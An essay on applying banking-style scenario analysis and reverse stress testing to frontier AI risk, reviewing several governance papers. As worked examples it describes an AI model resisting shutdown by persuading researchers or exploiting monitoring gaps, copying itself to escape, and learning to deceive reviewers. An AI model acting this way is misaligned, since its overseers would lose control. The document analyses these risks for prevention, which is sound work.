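# Scenario analysis and reverse stress testing for frontier AI developers

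## What scenario analysis, stress tests and reverse stress tests are

Scenario analysis, stress testing and reverse stress testing are methods for thinking through severe events before they happen. Banks use all three, largely because their supervisors expect it. Researchers, regulators and some companies have proposed these methods, or similar ones, for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. Bankruptcy is the usual worry about a bank, but for these developers it comes second to the worry that one of their models will contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping terrorists make a pathogen or by escaping its operators' control.

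In a scenario analysis, an organisation builds several plausible futures and works out the risks each would bring. Koessler and Schuett (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of ten techniques from other industries. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or beats people at a wide range of cognitive tasks.) A group picks a few driving forces, combines them in every consistent way and writes a short story for each combination. It then identifies the risks in each story and plans its responses. For example, two forces in an energy market, government intervention (hands-on or hands-off) and the prospects for natural gas (good or bad), give four scenarios. The scenarios are not forecasts, and Koessler and Schuett note that there is little evidence that scenarios made this way come true.

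A stress test checks whether an organisation would withstand a chosen severe scenario. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, calls for "severe but plausible" scenarios in its current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026). Typically, the analyst assumes a recession with set falls in output and house prices and a set rise in unemployment, then calculates how much capital the bank would have left. The supervisor compares the result with a minimum fixed beforehand.

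The Basel Committee defines a reverse stress test as "the process of assessing a pre-defined adverse outcome for an institution" and identifying scenarios that could lead to it. Its examples of adverse outcomes are a breach of regulatory ratios, insolvency and illiquidity. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), both at the US Federal Reserve, describe the ordinary question as "how bad is scenario X" and the reverse question as "what scenario breaks us".

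In a stress test, the analyst picks a scenario x and calculates L(x), the loss it would cause. In a reverse stress test, the analyst fixes a loss K and looks for scenarios with L(x) ≥ K. Many scenarios will usually qualify, most of them absurd, so the analyst also needs some measure of plausibility, p(x). One natural version of the problem is to find the scenario with the highest p(x) among those that reach K. Specialists in market risk solve such problems as constrained optimisation, but the calculation is optional. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) describes a range of practice from fully modelled searches to narratives that people work out by discussion.

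The terms overlap, which can be confusing. The Basel Committee uses "stress testing practices" to cover scenario analysis, reverse stress testing and sensitivity analysis (changing one factor and watching the response). A reverse stress test differs from the others in its starting point.

### The steps of a reverse stress test

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, requires a bank to "test its business plan to failure" in *Reverse Stress Testing* (2015). The wording dates back to at least December 2010, when it appeared in *Reverse stress testing requirements* (2010), an older text in the PRA's rulebook. At the time, bank supervisors were rewriting their expectations after the global financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Stress testing principles* (2018) replaced a set from May 2009 that the committee wrote to fix weaknesses the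 crisis had exposed in banks' stress tests.

Put together with the guidance around it, the British rule gives most of a working procedure:

1. Fix the failure endpoint, the outcome that the analysis assumes has happened. In guidance also titled *Reverse stress testing* (2015), the PRA places it at the point where the market loses confidence and the bank can no longer do business. Trading partners might refuse to deal with it, or shareholders might refuse to put in new money.
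2. List the routes to that endpoint. The rule calls for a range of adverse circumstances, and the guidance suggests including the collapse of a major trading partner.
3. Judge which routes are plausible. The bank has to assess how likely each one is and compare the result with its risk appetite, the amount of risk it has decided to accept.
4. Look along each plausible route for early signs and for the controls that would have to be weak or missing. The PRA's text has little on this. The nearest British equivalent is in the FCA's *MIFIDPRU 7.5 ICARA process* (2021), the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook chapter for investment firms. Each firm must name the levels of capital and liquid assets that would signal a credible risk of breaching its minimum requirements.
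5. Act on the findings. Where the risk of failure is too high, the bank must adopt measures to prevent or soften it. The guidance adds that these should be realistic, should allow for the time the bank would have to react, and may include changing the business plan itself.

Senior management or the governing body must approve the design and results at least once a year. Unlike the PRA, the FCA expects reverse stress tests only from investment firms with more complex businesses, though it can request one from any firm.

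The choice of endpoint affects the rest of the analysis. The PRA points out that a bank may fail well before its money runs out, so an analysis that started from the point where the money was gone would miss the period in which managers could still act. Similarly, an AI developer could start from mass casualties, or from an earlier event such as the theft of a model, after which the company can no longer control who uses it.

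### A worked example: 110 euro area banks in 2026

In 2026, the European Central Bank's supervisory arm, ECB Banking Supervision, ran a reverse stress test on 110 of the euro area's most significant banks. Each bank had to describe its own geopolitical scenario that would produce the same fall in its CET1 ratio, three percentage points. ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) reports the method and the results.

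A bank's CET1 (Common Equity Tier 1) ratio is its best-quality capital, mostly shareholders' money, divided by its assets, adjusted for how risky they are. A hypothetical bank with €15 billion of such capital and €100 billion of risk-adjusted assets has a ratio of 15%. If those assets stay the same, the bank has to find a chain of events that would cost it €3 billion and lower its ratio to 12%.

The ECB based the 300 basis points on historical losses. Over the last 15 to 20 years, which include the global financial crisis and the euro area debt crisis, the median loss was around 225 to 250 basis points in years when a banking sector in the EU lost capital. The ECB set its target somewhat higher and described it as conservative but not excessively severe. Banks could choose a larger loss, and about 20% did. A 300-point loss is a milder endpoint than the PRA's. It amounts to a very bad year,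 so the published results provide little information about what would make one of these banks fail.

Banks could not assume any government rescue beyond measures already in place, though they could assume that central banks would change interest rates. Their scenarios varied widely. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others chose escalation in Ukraine, a trade rupture between China and the United States, or tension around Taiwan. Most of the losses came from loans that borrowers stopped repaying or from a fall in interest income. The ECB also asked about operational problems, which did not count towards the 300 points, and 86 banks listed cyberattacks.

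Some banks needed much harsher shocks than others to reach the required capital loss. Such a bank may be safe, or it may be underestimating its risks because its models' projected losses barely rise as conditions worsen. An ordinary stress test would have shown a small loss at a bank with such models, which its managers could easily have found reassuring.

Several banks modelled a hypothetical loss of three percentage points of capital but projected hardly any strain on their liquidity. The median liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the outflows it would face in a month of stress, fell only from 186% to 163%, against a minimum of 100%. The ECB pointed out that capital losses and liquidity strain were closely linked in past crises.

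The ECB also judged some of the rescue plans too optimistic. Of the participating banks, 59% would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell portfolios or other assets, and 22% would raise new capital. Each of these plans looks reasonable for one bank acting alone, but the ECB's concern was that many banks would be trying to sell similar assets at the same time in a general crisis.

A poor result has modest and fairly uncertain consequences for a bank, even though the supervisor designs the exercise and reads every answer. Supervisors will raise the weaknesses with each bank, and poor analysis may count against a bank's governance in the yearly supervisory review, which could affect its capital requirement. The ECB ruled out any change to its Pillar 2 guidance, the additional capital it recommends on top of the requirements. ECB Banking Supervision explained in its press release that a traditional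 test measures the effect on capital, whereas a reverse test focuses on how well banks can analyse the threat.

### Why likelihoods are weak for AI catastrophes

The ECB could choose 300 basis points because European banks have lost capital many times and the losses were recorded. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, so their frequency can't be calculated from past cases. Koessler and Schuett use the term loosely for widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths, and observe that such events have never happened and most likely will not happen twice.

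A formula from Nagaraj and Lee shows how much the risk depends on the missing number. They consider an AI agent, a model that takes actions through software tools. If each step has a chance h of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps before a person reviews its work. If h is one in 10,000, the chance of harm is about 10%. If h is one in a million, it is about 0.1%. In both cases the agent would probably complete the 1,000 steps without an incident, so a clean run gives a developer little evidence about which value of h is right. Nagaraj and Lee add that attackers adapt, so even a long clean record is a poor guide to the future.

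Analysts also have to list the possible events before they can assign probabilities to them. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from frontier AI, treats making this list as the central problem. Many of the risks are ones nobody has thought of yet. Bank supervisors face a mild form of this problem, and the Basel Committee accepts scenarios with no historical basis where new vulnerabilities appear or where the data contain no severe crisis.

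Working backwards helps when the list of scenarios is incomplete. Nagaraj and Lee regard reverse stress testing as most valuable where the analyst cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which they think is generally the case with AI agents. This seems right, because an analyst who starts from "an outsider has copied the model" can look for ways it might have happened without first imagining the particular outsider. But the problem of estimating likelihood returns at the third step, when somebody has to decide which routes deserve money and attention. To avoid it, Koessler and Schuett suggest rating how vulnerable the company is to each route, given its controls, and leaving the probability out.

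A bank that finds a plausible route to a €3 billion loss can hold more capital against it. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI developers and users have no equivalent, because the harms cannot all be measured in the same unit and some are irreversible. They conclude that only prevention works for irreversible harms, such as the leak of a dataset, which makes the last step of the procedure more important than it is for a bank.

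### The same words for different things

Most of the AI material on this subject does not use the banks' terms. Much of it is in frontier safety frameworks, in which developers publish their rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what safeguards those risks require. In its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Meta describes starting from a set of catastrophic outcomes and then mapping "the potential causal pathways that could produce them". These are the first two steps of a reverse stress test, though Meta uses the term "threat scenarios".

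Among researchers, Koessler and Schuett recommend the fishbone method, in which a group writes down an undesired event and keeps asking how it might occur. They also encourage companies to try STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which works back from an undesired event to the reasons a system's controls might not prevent it. They describe both as backward reasoning and call neither a reverse stress test. Other scenario work appears in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) found that most structured scenario analysis in the AI safety literature was done for safety cases. A search for "reverse stress test" would therefore miss most of the similar work by AI companies and researchers.

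The phrase "stress test", by contrast, appears often but usually means something else. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes "alignment stress tests", where alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Testers pick out a property that the argument for a training method's safety depends on, then look for situations in which that property fails. Like a reverse stress test, this starts from a failure and looks for what would cause it. Google DeepMind acknowledges that such tests are better at exposing weaknesses than at guaranteeing that none remain, a limit that reverse stress tests share. But alignment stress tests examine a model, or an argument about a model, whereas the test required by the PRA's rule covers a company, including its plans and its managers' ability to react in time. A developer could run alignment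 stress tests regularly and still not know whether a worrying result would reach the person who decides on the release.

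## The 2023 review that recommended scenario analysis to AI companies

Koessler and Schuett wrote their review in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They assumed that AGI companies already used some established risk techniques in some situations, but expected to find gaps. They wrote that risk managers in other industries would find the techniques obvious, and that the techniques would not be enough to assess catastrophic risks from AI. Even so, they thought companies should not skip the easy step of looking at what other industries do. They suggested how a company could use each technique, but did not test any of them at a company.

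### From more than 100 techniques to ten

The reviewers started from IEC 31010:2019, an international standard that lists risk assessment techniques. They then looked through guidelines and textbooks from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and consulted risk management experts. This gave them more than 100 techniques, although the standard already contained most of the popular ones.

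They used four criteria to shorten the list:

- A technique had to work for harm to society as well as losses to the business. Value at risk, which estimates how much money a portfolio could lose in normal markets, failed this test.
- It could not neglect rare, extreme events. Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs, failed because it tends to play down unlikely disasters.
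- They dropped techniques for keeping people reliable at routine tasks, because no routine task at an AI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe if someone did it badly.
- They dropped many techniques that engineers developed for hardware failures.

The last two exclusions were provisional. Koessler and Schuett would reconsider them if, for example, employees had the job of overseeing a dangerous system.

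Of the remaining techniques, they prioritized those that can handle interactions between causes, bring together people with different knowledge, and give insight into future developments. They also preferred qualitative techniques but kept a few quantitative ones.

The review endorsed ten techniques, some more strongly than others. It "strongly recommended" risk taxonomies, the Delphi technique (repeated rounds of expert forecasts) and risk matrices, which rank risks by severity and likelihood. It "recommended" scenario analysis, the fishbone method, bow tie analysis and causal mapping, in which a group draws a map of how events affect one another. It only "encouraged" the other three, including STPA.

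### Building the scenarios

A scenario exercise begins with choosing an issue, a time horizon and driving forces, which are the events or trends that will most shape the outcome. For the AI market, Koessler and Schuett suggest forces such as the number of competitors, the open release of models and regulators' approach. For AI progress, one force could be a breakthrough that stops models from making things up. They suggest looking at several horizons, from the next few months to several years.

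The group can combine the forces in an event tree, a diagram of yes-or-no events in chronological order that branches at each event. A tree with n events has up to 2ⁿ scenarios, so three events give eight and six give 64, before the group removes inconsistent ones. A scenario matrix is smaller because it uses only the two most important forces, as in the energy example.

Participants can write the stories and discuss the risks in the same workshop or in separate ones, and they finish with strategies and emergency plans.

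Suppose a frontier AI developer wants to look one year ahead. It chooses two forces: how close its rivals are and whether the law requires an outside safety test before release.

| | The law requires an outside test | The law requires no outside test |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals are close behind** | Testing delays the release while foreign rivals go ahead. Risk: managers press the testers to finish early. | Each company moves its release forward in response to the others. Risk: they all cut their own safety tests short. |
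| **The developer is well ahead** | The company holds a finished model for months during testing. Risk: the model becomes an attractive target for thieves. | The company alone decides whether its model is safe. Risk: it overlooks a dangerous capability and no outsider catches the mistake. |

The developer could respond to the top-right scenario by fixing a minimum testing period before any race begins. For the bottom-left scenario, it could improve its security before it finishes training the model. The scenarios also suggest warning signs to watch for, which Koessler and Schuett count among the benefits of the method. For example, if rivals' release dates keep getting earlier, the top-right scenario is becoming more likely.

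The result depends heavily on which two forces the analysis starts with, and Koessler and Schuett acknowledge that the method offers no guidance on how to choose or combine them. Both forces in this example lie outside the company, which follows naturally from their definition of scenario analysis as a study of the environment an organisation operates in. A developer that followed the procedure exactly could study its competitors and regulators carefully and never ask what would happen if its own staff ignored a warning.

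### Emergency scenarios start from a failure and go forward

Koessler and Schuett also propose using scenario analysis to prepare for emergencies. In this version, participants list worst cases instead of driving forces. The review's three examples are that someone leaks a model, tests show that a model has high situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), or a model "escapes" onto the internet. The group then works out what could follow. For instance, outsiders could misuse the leaked model, and the model with high situational awareness would be more likely to deceive people. Finally, the group writes emergency response plans.

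A reverse stress test could also start from a leaked model. In the emergency exercise, the group takes the leak as given and asks what damage would follow and how the company should respond. In a reverse stress test, it would work backward from the leak and ask who could have copied the model, which alarm did not go off and why nobody noticed. A company that did only the emergency exercise might end up with a good response plan but still have the same security weakness. Doing both would take little extra work, since the list of worst cases is the same.

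### The fishbone diagram

Koessler and Schuett use the fishbone method for backward reasoning. The undesired event is the head of the fish, and the bones are categories of cause, such as equipment, people, methods and management. The group goes through the categories one at a time, asking how the event might occur, until the answers stop being useful. In their aviation example, a plane's tyre fails. One equipment cause is mismatched tyres, which result from replacing an old tyre with a newer version.

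The review suggests that an AI company could draw a fishbone diagram when it plans a training run or a test of a model's dangerous capabilities. The head could be "the model avoids being shut down", with one bone for the model's capabilities, another for the researchers and another for the test procedure. The group might ask whether the model could persuade a researcher to leave it running, or whether there is a time, such as a change of shift, when nobody is checking what it does. These questions bring in human and organisational causes, which a test of the model alone would miss. In another version, the bones are the stages of development in order, and the group asks how each stage contributes to the risk.

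A fishbone diagram covers the first two steps of a reverse stress test, fixing the endpoint and listing routes to it. But it shows causes separately, whereas a reverse stress test needs a set of circumstances that would together produce the failure. For example, a persuasive model and a gap between shifts in its two-person monitoring might cause harm only in combination. Koessler and Schuett concede that the method cannot represent feedback loops and similar interactions, and they consider it unsuitable for analysing competition between AI companies.

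Fault trees, an older engineering method, can at least record that two causes must occur together. Koessler and Schuett excluded them as too simple on their own for catastrophic AI risks, because they treat everything as yes-or-no events in linear chains. The two researchers admit that the same objection applies to fishbone diagrams, but they kept those partly because the categories give a group more structure and partly because the method is quick enough for a company to try.

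The method also ends with participants discussing which causes matter most. It does not require them to judge whether each route is plausible or to compare it with the risk that the company has decided to accept. The British banking rule requires banks to do both.

### The bow tie

Bow tie analysis adds the company's controls. The undesired event is the knot in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The group places preventive controls between the causes and the knot to stop the event, and reactive controls between the knot and the consequences to limit the damage.

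Koessler and Schuett work through the case of a model that copies itself during or just after training. It might already have access to spare hardware, or persuade somebody to provide it. To prevent this, the company could cut the training computers off from other networks and require several people to approve any access. If the model copied itself anyway, the copies might survive a shutdown, or the company might not know whether it had found them all. The company's reactive controls would include software that detects copies and a plan for responding to the incident.

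A more elaborate bow tie also covers "escalation factors" (conditions that could make a control fail) and the audits, training and maintenance that keep controls working. These additions are the closest the bow tie comes to the fourth step of a reverse stress test, in which the analyst looks for controls that would have to be weak or missing.

But a bow tie can make a company look better protected than it is. Koessler and Schuett point out that the method ignores interactions between controls. Suppose one administrator can approve access to the hardware and switch off the software that detects copies. The diagram would show two controls, although one bribed or careless person could defeat both. For such problems, Koessler and Schuett suggest moving on to STPA, which takes much longer to learn and apply.

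The knot, or middle event, also has no set scale. The European Central Bank told each bank how much capital to lose, so each bank had to describe a shock large enough to cause that loss. By contrast, "the model copies itself" could mean one copy on an internal server or thousands of copies around the world, and controls that would stop the first might be useless against the second. A developer could fix this by defining the event more precisely.

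Koessler and Schuett like bow tie diagrams partly because they are easy to explain to executives and auditors. They also warn that some of the diagrams would need strong protection, since an attacker could use them to find weak points. A company would therefore find it difficult to publish a good one.

### Stress testing is missing from the appendix

An appendix to the review lists 35 techniques that Koessler and Schuett considered but left out, with a reason for each. Neither stress testing nor reverse stress testing is among them. A footnote about red teaming, where testers try to make a model produce harmful output, does suggest that some of that work would fit better under a term like "boundary or stress testing". That would be a test of a model, like Google DeepMind's alignment stress tests.

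Koessler and Schuett do not explain the omission. The appendix covers only popular techniques. Together, the appendix and the chosen ten include fewer than half of the 100 or more techniques they found, so they may have come across stress testing and not listed it. The omission is still surprising, because finance was one of the four industries they searched and bank supervisors had required reverse stress tests for years.

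Koessler and Schuett rejected other methods from finance, including value at risk and business impact analysis (which identifies a company's critical processes), as limited to financial risks. A reverse stress test as banks run it would face the same objection, because its endpoint is the bank's own failure. But an analyst can replace insolvency with mass casualties and follow the same steps, whereas value at risk makes little sense without a portfolio. Reverse stress tests also meet two of the review's other criteria, since they concentrate on severe events and can do without precise probabilities. Koessler and Schuett seem more likely to have overlooked the method, or thought the fishbone covered it, than to have considered it and found it unsuitable.

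### The limits they admit

Koessler and Schuett advise companies not to treat scenarios as predictions, given the lack of evidence that they come true. They also say that the quality of a scenario exercise largely depends on who takes part. Participants need the right knowledge, and people who use a technique badly can create a false sense of security. They recommend workshops that bring together different parts of the company, and suggest hiring experienced risk analysts. These steps should make participants less likely to miss an obvious scenario, though they don't guarantee that participants will think of the one that matters.

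The review's most important reservation is that the exercise is only worth doing if the results affect decisions. It notes that a risk assessment may be easier and cheaper to carry out than to act on, and it calls on companies to set up structures and processes to make sure they act, but it doesn't describe these. It also leaves open how a company should decide what level of risk to accept. Without such a level, a group could find a plausible route to disaster and have no agreed basis for saying that the company must act.

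The review recommends that companies assess risks before training a model as well as before releasing it, but it describes scenario analysis as most useful for background information. Fishbone diagrams and bow ties can also inform a particular decision. On this view, scenario analysis would shape how executives think about the coming year, but the case for delaying a particular model would have to come from other techniques.

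### How later reviews treat the proposal

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes seven of the ten techniques among its examples of methods for managing AI risk. It leaves out causal mapping, checklists and cross-impact analysis, which estimates how events change one another's likelihood. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which describes current practice and makes no policy recommendations. Its tables of examples, which are explicitly not exhaustive, include neither stress testing nor reverse stress testing.

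AI companies do not necessarily use the methods on the list. The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), illustrated scenario analysis with an example from the energy industry. A year later, Bengio and colleagues cited work that used scenarios to explore the risks and impacts of AI models, which is some progress. They report that researchers have proposed fishbone diagrams for analysing AI incidents, but they give no example of an AI company using fishbone diagrams or bow ties. They describe threat modelling and risk taxonomies as the prominent ways of identifying risks, and name Meta and Anthropic as companies that use threat modelling.

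This doesn't show that the companies chose the better methods. Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence that any AI risk management practices work in the real world, partly because there is too little incident reporting to judge by. What the companies call threat modelling may also overlap with scenario analysis. In cybersecurity, the term means finding threats to a system, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in frontier AI it sometimes means working out the threats that the system poses to society, in a way that resembles scenario analysis.

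Ziosi and colleagues list the unsolved problems at each stage of risk management. They repeat the 2023 advice on fishbone diagrams, including the warning about complex interactions, and list how to handle such interactions as an open problem. They classify it as a mismatch between AI and traditional risk management, rather than a case of companies applying a sound method poorly. If they are right, using fishbone diagrams more diligently would not be enough to solve it.

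The 2023 review treats scenario analysis mainly as a way to identify consequences. It cites a set of scenarios, ranging from gradual adoption of AI to global catastrophe, from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its main concern is that developers often assess a model early, while many of the model's harms appear only after other companies have built products on it. A developer that wrote its scenarios before release would have to guess at uses that did not exist yet.

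Their review also raises a difficulty with bow tie diagrams. Engineers in older industries know from long experience how often a control fails, but many controls on AI models are recent, and some have no sustained record of use. A developer can therefore include a safeguard in the diagram without knowing whether it would stop 50% or 99% of attempts.

Ziosi and colleagues do mention one kind of stress test, in a passage on choosing between options. Climate and disaster planners use robust decision making, in which they test each option against many plausible futures to find one that performs reasonably well across them. An AI developer could use it to compare releasing a model now with waiting six months, for example. This would tie the scenarios directly to a decision, which Koessler and Schuett said was essential. However, Ziosi and colleagues consider such techniques largely untested for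 frontier AI.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* found that researchers often develop scenarios and risk estimates separately, so a developer can have a detailed scenario for a catastrophe with no estimate of how likely it is.

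## Attaching numbers to scenarios

Two proposals from late 2025 address this gap by giving each scenario a probability and a loss. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, by Chloé Touzet and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation SaferAI, adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Dark Speculation*, by Daniel Carpenter and three co-authors at Harvard, borrows methods from insurers, who sometimes have to price disasters that have never happened.

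### The scenario comes before the estimate

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as scenario building closely tied to risk estimation. Each scenario traces one hazard to one harm, including the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order (including what people do), and the safeguards that might work or fail along the way. The analyst then estimates how likely each step is and how bad the outcome would be.

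Most published estimates for AI measure only what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as one input to a risk model, because it leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm would come about.

They review seven ways of building scenarios, including the bow tie. The examples in this table are theirs:

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
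| Fault tree | Works back from a failure through "and" and "or" combinations of causes | AI disinformation destabilises an election: the fakes are convincing and human checks miss them |
| Event tree | Works forward from one event and branches wherever a safeguard holds or fails | A company releases a model that can build phishing schemes. Do criminals adapt it? Do existing defences detect it? |
| Failure mode and effects analysis | Takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow | Training rewards a model for tricking human reviewers, so it learns to deceive |
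| STPA | Looks for control actions that would be unsafe in context | An automated filter approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory protocol, and the human override comes too late |

Koessler and Schuett rejected fault trees as too simple for catastrophic AI risks. Touzet and colleagues use them, partly because a fault tree shows which combinations of causes to estimate first. Suppose a failure requires cause A and either B or C. The smallest sufficient combinations, called minimal cut sets, are A with B, and A with C. Since A appears in both, it deserves attention before B or C.

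Nuclear engineers combine an event tree, which lays out how an accident could unfold, with a fault tree for each safety system, which gives the chance that the system fails when needed. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do this on a large scale. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved a series of equipment failures and human errors of the kind that older methods had struggled to predict.

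### Getting probabilities from experts

Nuclear engineers can take many of their probabilities from component tests and past failures. AI developers have few such records, so Touzet and colleagues suggest asking experts for estimates. They recommend formal procedures such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and revise their answers. They also recommend that experts practise giving probabilities and that panels include people with varied backgrounds. Experts may overestimate the likelihood of a risk because people discuss it a lot.

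SaferAI has tried attaching numbers to cyberattack scenarios. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from a success. Experts estimate these quantities first for attackers who use little or no AI, then for attackers who have a model of a given ability.

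The researchers use test results to link a model's ability to risk. In an earlier study, Murray showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve. At each level of difficulty, the experts estimated the probability that an attacker with such a model would complete one step of an attack.

In the SaferAI method, each expert gives a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation draws values from those ranges to show how widely the results vary. The output can be a statement such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion". Few people know both AI and a particular kind of attack, so Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), compares the two sets of estimates.

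Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation cannot improve on the experts' guesses, and they warn that people tend to trust a number more than it deserves. Murray and colleagues reply that numbers are at least easier to prove wrong. If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage and next year's figures show no change, somebody can find the mistake. This is a good argument when applied to cybercrime, where losses occur every year, but a much weaker one when applied to a catastrophe that has never happened.

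### A four-step example with invented numbers

Suppose a criminal group tries to use a developer's new model to black out a regional power grid. Four things have to go wrong for the attack to succeed, and different teams estimate the probability of each separately. All the numbers below are invented.

| Step | Range | Best estimate | Safety teams fully staffed | Safety teams short-staffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
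| 1. Tests before release miss the model's hacking ability | 10–30% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 2. The group gets past the model's safeguards | 20–50% | 30% | 20% | 70% |
| 3. Monitoring staff fail to notice in time | 10–40% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| 4. The attack causes the blackout | 1–10% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Multiplying the low ends of the ranges gives 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000. The high ends give 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.006, or about 1 in 170. The second figure is 300 times the first, although none of the individual ranges looks unreasonable. The high end of step 4 is 10 times its low end, a larger ratio than in any other step, so better evidence about power grids would narrow the result most.

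These extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, because all four teams would have to be wrong in the same direction to reach either one. If each range is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and the teams' errors are unrelated, the combined 90% interval runs from about 1 in 13,000 to 1 in 630. A Monte Carlo simulation would give roughly the same result.

The best estimates multiply to 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. But that calculation assumes the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one does not make a failure at the next more likely. Suppose there is a 20% chance that managers have left the safety teams short-staffed to meet a release date. The last two columns show the probability for each step with and without short-staffing. The weighted averages still match the best estimates: for step 1, 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%.

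With short-staffed teams, the chance of a blackout is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.0126. With fully staffed teams, it is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001. Weighting the two gives 0.2 × 0.0126 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.0026, or about 1 in 385. This is more than four times the figure calculated by assuming independence, and it lies outside the simulation's 90% interval. If a blackout would cost $20 billion, the expected loss from one attempt rises from $12 million to $52 million. About 97% of the risk comes from cases with short-staffed teams, which the simple multiplication leaves out.

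The teams could have avoided the error by estimating how likely each step was given that the earlier steps had already happened. A missed danger is evidence of short staffing, so once the tests have missed something, the probability that the safeguards fail is 50%, not 30%. By the same reasoning, the probability for step 3 is 52%. Multiplying 20%, 50%, 52% and 5% gives the correct probability, 0.0026.

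Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for this problem. In such a network, "short-staffed" would be a point on a diagram with arrows to the three steps it affects, and the analyst would enter a probability for each combination. They also suggest copulas, functions that describe how risks move together but not why.

All this requires more guesses. The example needs four probabilities if the steps are independent and eight if they share one cause. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that larger networks become hard to compute and that experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and finds no consensus on what the state of the art is in AI risk modelling. Murray co-wrote the paper, so even people who developed these methods regard them as unfinished.

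### Who would do the modelling

Touzet and colleagues sketch one possible division of the work. Regulators would require developers to build risk models that account for dependence between steps, and independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would compare the results with a risk tolerance set beforehand to decide whether to certify a system for release. Developers would have to keep updating their models as test results and incidents came in, and to state how confident they were in each estimate.

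The paper leaves several decisions to policymakers, including whether modelling should be compulsory, whether the results should be public and whether AI needs an international standards body like the one for nuclear power.

An auditor in this arrangement would have to check for omissions as well as arithmetic errors. The developer in the example could report 1 in 1,700 instead of 1 in 385 by leaving out the staffing problem, without making any false entries in its table. To catch this, the auditor would need to know how the company works, which a risk model submitted on paper might not show.

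### Imagining a disaster before pricing it

Carpenter and colleagues start from an exercise American insurers already do. Under the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers received a description of a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. It specified 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods the contamination would reach. The insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

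Such an estimate is possible only because the scenario is specific. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers within 200 metres of a street corner, but it can't do this for "a terrorist attack in a large city" because that description gives no exact location.

Carpenter and colleagues want the same for AI, which still lacks a list of possible harms. When a new drug might damage the liver, by contrast, doctors already know what liver damage looks like but need to learn how often the drug causes it. Carpenter and colleagues also want to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing worse can happen than the worst event on record.

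In one proposal, a body called the Agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, called the Community, estimates how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and what it would cost. The Agency combines these numbers with estimates for disasters that have happened, then publishes the story and the results. It then starts on another story, so each round covers one more event that had not been imagined before.

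In one of their AI stories, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which 5,000 people ride before the system closes. Stories should include at least one turning point, where a different action by a person or a machine would have prevented the disaster. Here, the terrorist's request to the model could trigger checks on laboratories and warnings to passengers. The Agency could then send the underwriters a version of the story with that safeguard, and the fall in their estimate would suggest what the safeguard is worth.

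Carpenter and colleagues keep the scenario writers separate from the underwriters so that the underwriters can be sceptical. A vivid scenario may frighten the people who wrote it, and someone else should be free to say that it is almost impossible.

The proposal depends on estimates of both what an event would cost and how likely it is. The Atlanta exercise is a precedent only for the first, because insurers were asked what a bomb would cost them but not how likely it was. An insurer that can value the buildings near a street corner may have no idea how often terrorists will use AI to make nerve agents.

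### What the formal model assumes

In the model, each kind of catastrophe k has an average number of events per year, λₖ, and an average loss per event, ξₖ. Its expected yearly loss is λₖ × ξₖ, and the overall estimate is the sum of these losses across observed and imagined catastrophes. In the model, an analyst who does no organised speculation notices each imagined risk only with probability πₖ, so their estimate is too low, on average, by the sum of (1 − πₖ) × λₖ × ξₖ across the imagined risks.

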